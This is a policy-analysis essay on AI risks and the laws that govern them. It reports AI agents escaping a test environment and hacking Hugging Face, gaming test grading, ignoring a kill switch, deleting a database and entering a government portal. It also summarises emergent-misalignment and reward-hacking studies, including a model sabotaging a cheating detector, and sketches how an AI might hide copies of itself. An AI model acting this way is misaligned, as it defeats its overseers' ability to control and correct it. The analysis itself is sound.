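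Even if Amodei is right about the swarm, the damage he described is in the billions of dollars, which might not count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. People have also recovered from large computer failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, and nearly all the affected machines were working again within about ten days. A swarm would be harder to deal with because it could attack repaired computers again. But it needs working computers and connections, so doing too much damage to the internet would weaken the swarm.

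An attack on infrastructure could kill many more people. Engineers could restart a power grid that attackers had only switched off, but replacing destroyed large transformers could take a year or more, and people would die as hospitals, water pumps and refrigeration failed. One expert in the Delphi study compared AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, saying that people probably could not stop all of them but could recover if they prepared. Grey and Segerie note an argument that civilisation could possibly collapse and never be rebuilt, but that this is extremely unlikely. An attack on infrastructure could therefore plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but it would probably become an existential threat only if it set off something worse, such as a nuclear war, or was the final shock on Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway.

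Stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, would do no immediate damage but could not be reversed. The thief could run the model without the company's monitoring, retrain it to ignore its safeguards and copy it for others. One Delphi participant observed that if a model costs a trillion dollars to train, hacking the company is much cheaper. Theft could also remove the head start that defenders gain when a company restricts a powerful model, and push rival governments to develop AI faster. It would be an existential concern if the stolen model could help design a pandemic, but not if the model was merely good at office work.

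Hacking could most directly become an existential threat if an AI system used its own hacking skill to escape human control. The system would have to leave its developers' computers and copy its weights elsewhere. It would then have to obtain computing power and survive people's attempts to remove it, which would be much harder. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, but Hugging Face contained their attack.

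If an AI system copied itself, defenders would struggle to find every copy. With a 95% chance of finding each of 100 independently hidden copies, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding them all. But a frontier model needs many specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in data centres whose owners bill for their use. A hundred copies would therefore be hard to hide unless the system could shrink itself or take over the data centres' monitoring. One Delphi participant rated the companies that provide computing power as extremely vulnerable because control of their machines would help an AI system become more capable.

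Another participant expected that by 2030 AI would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, long enough for sustained attacks on infrastructure. METR's uncertain estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that AI may be able to complete tasks this long well before 2030. But to pose an existential threat, a system would also have to keep pursuing an aim that people opposed, and it wouldn't get such an aim just from being able to hack. Instrumental convergence is the main argument that such an aim could arise without anyone choosing it.

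### Misinformation: failing to agree on a danger, or helping someone seize power

Misinformation could make another existential danger harder to stop. To respond to an engineered disease or a dangerous AI system, enough people have to notice it, believe the warnings and agree on what to do. One Delphi participant feared that losing a shared sense of reality would destroy the "coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes".

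If a hypothetical danger had a 2% chance of arising this century, and society would recognise and stop it nine times out of ten, the chance of disaster would be 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. If misinformation reduced society's success rate to seven times out of ten, the chance would rise to 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. Misinformation would have tripled the risk without creating a new danger.

The weak point is the assumption that misinformation would reduce the success rate that much. Another participant thought its effect was limited, because people already know little about public affairs and already get plenty of misleading information from familiar sources. The measured effects of AI persuasion on political opinions are also mostly modest and fade. Stopping some dangers also doesn't require public agreement, since a company can switch off a dangerous model and a few governments can close a laboratory.

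Misinformation would matter most where many people have to cooperate, as in a pandemic, or where the danger isn't yet visible and people have to rely on expert judgement, as with the risk of losing control of AI. But people already disagree about that risk in good faith, so if they failed to act on it, it would be hard to tell how much of the failure was due to false information.

Misinformation could also help someone seize power. During a coup, false reports that the president has fled or that the army has changed sides need to fool soldiers and officials for only a few hours. A correction the next day, which can rescue an election campaign, may come too late to stop a coup.

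In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, someone circulated a deepfake in which the country's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to surrender. It failed, partly because Zelenskyy was free to deny it and Ukrainians had other ways to hear from him. A better fake would have faced the same obstacles. Someone who had already arrested the president and taken over the broadcasters would have a better chance.

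A seizure of power would be an existential threat only if the new regime could never be removed and had enough control to decide humanity's future. Past dictatorships have ended through death, revolt, economic failure or defeat by other countries. AI could weaken some of these limits if it were used to monitor the population and replace soldiers who might refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. False news could help a dictator take office, but the dictator would stay in power mainly through surveillance and force.

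The Delphi estimate of 18.0% for power centralisation is only loosely related to this route, because the category also includes companies growing rich and sharing the benefits unfairly, which may be harmful without involving a dictator. The study's scale rates an authoritarian takeover as severe and global democratic collapse or authoritarian "lock-in" as catastrophic. The difficult step for misinformation is getting from a takeover to global collapse or lock-in.

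### Bias: whether it shares a cause with misalignment

It is hard to see how bias could lead directly to extinction. Bias means treating some groups worse than others without justification, whereas extinction would affect everyone. A biased hiring program used by thousands of companies can ruin careers, but it has no way to kill people or keep power over them.

A worldwide, permanent system of oppression would be existential in Ord's sense, and bias could determine whom it oppressed. The highest level on the Delphi scale for unequal treatment is systemic oppression throughout the world, one step above "apartheid-like conditions". One participant wrote that governments already choose to use AI to discriminate on a large scale, and gave China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, as an example. But the regime's power would make such a system permanent, and a regime with perfectly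 accurate software could be just as hard to remove.

A better argument for a connection is that bias and misalignment can both result from a badly specified aim. The American hospital software ranked patients by cost when hospitals cared about need, and OpenAI's agents attacked a test's grading instead of solving its problems. In both cases, the system delivered the measurable result developers asked for instead of what they wanted.

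A less dramatic example from the Delphi study shows how close the two problems can be. One participant described a widely shared story about a programming agent that deleted part of a company's live database during a task. The agent followed a step in its own plan that conflicted with what its user wanted. Like the hospital program, it caused harm without malice. The participant added that the same mistake in an aviation database would cause mayhem.

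A badly specified aim can cause both bias and misalignment, but it explains only some cases of each. Even when a program's aim is good, missing training data or a conflict between measures of fairness can produce bias. Misalignment can arise when developers specify the right aim but the system learns a different one that earned the same rewards in training.

The hospital program could only rank patients, so researchers could study it for as long as they liked and then change what it predicted. An AI agent with the wrong aim, however, can act on it, and a capable one might hide what it does. Fixing the aims of narrow programs is useful practice, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work on a system that recognises when people are testing it.

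### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models have found that a narrow fault in training can lead to general misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then tested the model on questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

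In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on the same kind of flawed code did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the question, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. A hacker who could slip bad examples into a company's training data might be able to create such a model deliberately.

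In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. OpenAI researchers traced it partly to internal activity associated with a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely restore normal behaviour.

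Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) comes closest to the problem of a badly specified aim. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it deliberately weakened the program in 12% of attempts. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

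These results make it more plausible that a small flaw in what developers reward could lead to a much larger problem. They are weaker evidence of an existential threat. Most of the misaligned answers were crude and easy to notice, and a model that sometimes praises enslaving humanity may not have a lasting plan to do it. The sabotage is more worrying, because it could weaken the tools people use to keep AI under control.

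None of these experiments trained a model on biased hiring or lending decisions, so they do not show that discrimination can lead to misalignment. The security class result suggests that it often might not. Past hiring records usually look like ordinary work, even when the recruiters were biased, so a model could copy their preferences without learning that it should harm people. Examples in which the assistant openly sets out to cheat one group might have a different effect. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same unfair decisions, one with a neutral explanation and the other with a hostile explanation, then asking both about unrelated subjects.

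## How laws and safeguards differ from one harm to another

Most of the harms AI causes now leave victims who can complain. An applicant rejected by a biased program can sue, a court can award compensation, and the employer can change the program before it hires again. Regulators also learn from each case what tends to go wrong. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court able to remedy the harm. There are also no past cases to learn from, so a law to prevent it has to restrict people who have not yet harmed anyone.

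This makes it much harder to decide how much proof regulators should need. If they had to prove harm before acting, they would always be too late to prevent an irreversible one, but with no need for proof they could forbid almost anything. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels have mostly compromised by requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, assess their models and report dangerous incidents.

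The main laws stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-discrimination law | Employers, lenders and landlords | Intent, or an unjustified difference between groups | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers and users of software for hiring, credit, policing and similar decisions | Selling or using the system | Most apply from 2 December 2027 |
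| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Makers and users of software that influences important decisions | A decision about a job, loan, home or similar | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force |
| EU AI Act, labelling rules | Makers and users of generative AI | Making or publishing artificial content | In force since 2 August 2026 |
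| China's labelling rules | AI services and online platforms | Making or spreading artificial content | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who post intimate images without consent, and platforms | Posting the image; for platforms, a request from the victim | In force; platform duties since 19 May 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Attackers exploiting a flaw; later, selling the product | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
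| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Training with more than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of those models | Selling the model, with extra duties for the most powerful | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

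### Bias: a retreat from prevention

American anti-discrimination law recognises two kinds of case. In one, an employer treats people differently on purpose. In the other, a rule that looks neutral shuts out more of one group, and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. The Supreme Court accepted the second kind in 1971, in a case about a power company that demanded school diplomas for jobs that did not need them. The plaintiffs in the Workday case are also making this second kind of claim. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but they must first suspect a pattern that may be visible only in the employer's records.

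The EU AI Act would impose duties earlier, before anyone applies for a job. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Its maker will have to check the training data, document the system and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only delayed requirements that were excessive to begin with.

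The rules cover programs already on the market by the new date only if their makers significantly change the design. A company could sell a hiring program in November 2027, and a recruiter could use it for years without these duties applying, though Europe's ordinary bans on discrimination still would.

Colorado gave up most of its preventive rules before they took effect. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by algorithms, assess their systems every year and report problems to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. The federal government asked to join the suit, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. In May the state replaced the law with one that contains none of these duties.

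Under the new law, an employer must tell applicants in advance that software will influence the decision. If the employer rejects an applicant, it must explain the software's role in the decision within 30 days. The applicant can correct false personal data and ask for a review by a person with authority to overrule the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

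Enforcement will also start slowly. A federal court order requested by both sides temporarily stops the attorney general from bringing cases, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives businesses no basis for planning.

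The new duties should help an applicant whom the program rejected because of a wrong date or a missing qualification. They are much weaker against bias, because applicants cannot demand a correction to the score itself, and an explanation sent to one person doesn't show that the program rejected 30% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones. Finding that difference requires comparing the groups, and the yearly assessments that might have included such a comparison are gone.

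### Misinformation: rules about platforms and labels, not truth

The US Constitution protects many false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Prosecutors and regulators therefore usually have to show a further wrong, such as fraud or defamation, to punish a falsehood. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden $6 million, but for faking the caller's number. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because federal law shields platforms from liability for users' posts and the other because it restricted free speech.

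The Take It Down Act avoids this difficulty by covering only intimate images, real or AI-made, published without the subject's consent. Nobody has to decide whether a political claim is true, and the victim is easy to identify. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups worry that people will use false requests to remove lawful pictures, since a platform may simply delete them to meet the deadline.

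There are good reasons not to let officials punish falsehood in general. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for what they called false comments about a new illness, which turned out to be COVID-19.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms are run, so enforcing it doesn't require judging whether individual posts are true. The largest platforms must assess each year how their services could damage elections and public debate, then reduce those risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification ticks, a poor advert archive and obstructing researchers.

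Labelling rules require people to disclose that AI produced their content, without restricting what the content says. In the EU, anyone who publishes a deepfake must say so, and makers of generative AI must add marks that software can read. Systems already on sale in August had until 2 December to add the marks. The duty for text is much weaker because it apparently covers only text that no person has reviewed or edited, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. A propagandist could probably avoid it by checking each post before publishing. China requires both visible and hidden labels, and platforms there must look for the hidden ones and warn users.

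Labels on AI-generated content are most informative when the publisher is honest, because a propagandist can use an open-weight model that adds no mark, or remove the mark. If nearly all legitimate AI images carry a label, people may even be quicker to believe a fake that doesn't.

### Cyberattacks: who answers when nobody meant to attack

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whether or not AI helped. The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties for manufacturers of products with security flaws. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to design their products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. In 2023, while the law was still a draft, security experts warned that early reporting would give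 government agencies a list of unrepaired flaws that spies and thieves would want.

Security researchers normally give a maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they make it public, but this is more a custom than a legal duty. AI companies decide for themselves which defenders may use their best hacking models. OpenAI, for example, opened its GPT-6 Cyber model to selected customers after it had found 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Such restrictions are a form of nonproliferation, so they help only until rival models catch up.

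Criminal law is hard to apply to an AI agent that attacks without instructions, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended to gain access. California is trying civil law instead. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. Bonta's office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

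Bonta wants the lawsuit to prevent future harm as well as address past harm. The state has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents, even where no law specifies how.

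### Loss of control: duties before anyone is hurt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names loss of control among the dangers it addresses. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

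This threshold is far below both extinction and the million deaths in the Delphi study of AI risks. A law that covered only larger disasters would almost never apply. But the definition covers only single incidents, so it excludes the slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes, however great the total harm.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, and how they protect its weights from theft. It does not set a level of risk that companies must stay below. Several companies had already written such frameworks voluntarily, but the law adds a fine of up to $1 million for a company that doesn't follow its own.

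This arrangement can discourage ambitious commitments, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI had already allowed for such weakening in its 2025 framework, where it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's report on the state laws, nevertheless considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

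New York copied most of California's definitions but requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in January and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

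The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks these models pose to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which partly includes misinformation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act. The fines are much larger than California's. A company with $2 billion in turnover could owe 3%, or $60 million.

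The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws for a year, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of its main attempts is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

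No law in the table requires a company to stop training a model that might escape control. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Otherwise, companies decide for themselves whether to pause, and Anthropic can choose when to end its current training delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because one company's delay does not stop the others.

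The same problem arises between countries. A state can protect its job applicants from bias whatever its neighbours do, but it cannot protect its people from a system that escapes control abroad. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain, which has no general AI law of its own, plans to seek agreement on the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

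### One model put to four uses

Suppose that in January 2027 a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue offers a frontier model across the United States. An employer in Denver uses it to screen applicants, a political consultant uses it to write for 300 fake accounts, and a criminal uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software. During ordinary research inside the company, the model carries on for six hours after engineers tell it to stop.

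If a model that screens job applicants rejects too many older people, the employer is liable under age discrimination law. The developer might be too, depending on how courts decide cases like the one against Workday. Colorado's law also requires the employer to explain each rejection. If the employer sent no explanation to 500 rejected applicants and a court counted each as a violation, the fines could reach $10 million.

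**Fake accounts.** The consultant's posts are mostly lawful speech, even if misleading. The platform can delete the accounts under its own rules, and the AI company can close the consultant's account. The consultant would face legal trouble mainly for more specific acts, such as defaming an opponent or telling people the wrong date to vote (which some states forbid). If the accounts targeted Europeans on a very large platform, the platform would also have to address the risk.

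**Finding flaws.** If a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and break in, the criminal is legally responsible. If the software is also sold in Europe, its maker must report the flaw within 24 hours of learning about the attack. The AI company has to report the attack under California's SB 53 only if it meets the law's definition of a catastrophe. An attack that a person closely directed apparently would not, even if it did $2 billion of damage. If the model had broken in on its own, the hospital could sue the AI company. California no longer lets a defendant argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), but the hospital would still have to prove its case.

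If an AI model ignores a command to stop and nobody is hurt, its developer is responsible but might not have to report anything. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that openly keeps working isn't deceiving anyone, but if it falsely recorded that it had stopped, the developer might have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York.

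The fourth case is the most relevant to an existential threat, yet it carries the lightest consequences. A developer that failed to report the deceptive version would face a penalty of at most $1 million in California, a tenth of the employer's possible fine for its missing letters. The case is also realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a "kill switch", and the company had to pause training. The developer might still have to mention such an event in the summaries of internal risk that it sends to the state, usually every three months.

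### Measures that help with several harms

A single incident report can serve more than one purpose. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, an early warning would have helped officials repair the portal and researchers understand why the agent behaved that way. OpenAI told the government 29 days after documenting the breach internally. California and New York set much shorter deadlines, but probably neither would have applied, because the breach injured nobody and did little damage. A wider definition of an incident might therefore help more than a shorter deadline.

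Outsiders will also learn little from the reports, because both states keep them confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and security. California will publish yearly summaries without company names from 2027, and New York from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Outside testers can look for bias, security flaws and signs of deception, but these jobs need different skills and access. Two California laws signed in September regulate who may do this testing. Auditors must register from 2029, and they cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the same company for the matter under audit. The laws do not require AI companies to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI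 Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to consider placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Such access matters more for loss of control than for bias, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in daily use.

Employees often know about a danger before any tester does. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If a report contributed to a company's decision to punish someone, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

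The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It also does not cover an engineer who discovers that hiring software excludes older people, although California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report illegal conduct to the government. The EU protects people who report breaches of any part of the AI Act.

### Where the aims conflict

Open-weight models help people who study bias, such as Tripathy and Buckmann, and people who defend computers, such as Hugging Face's investigators. A company that hosts its own model can correct a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. But it cannot recall weights it has released, and once thousands of people have copies, each of them decides whether to obey an order to shut the model down.

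How much this matters depends on the harm. A flawed open-weight hiring model is a nuisance because each employer must install the correction, but courts can deal with those that don't. A model able to help design a pandemic would be far more dangerous, since one careless or malicious owner might be enough to cause one. Developers could reduce the conflict by giving auditors and defenders early access and releasing the weights only after testing. They would have to be confident in the tests, because they could not reverse the release.

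Protecting people from bias can also conflict with protecting their privacy. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from most groups but 30% from one ethnic minority. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, an auditor would need about 290 qualified applicants from the minority and 290 from other groups. If the minority makes up 5% of qualified applicants, the auditor would have to know the ethnicity of about 5,800 of them to find 290 from the minority.

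European law normally restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health or religion, though the AI Act makes an exception where developers strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. Researchers who lack the data have to guess, as Coots and colleagues did with borrowers' race, but an employer that collects it could misuse it or have it stolen by hackers. An independent auditor could hold the data so that the employer never sees it, but the auditor's computers would then become a target.
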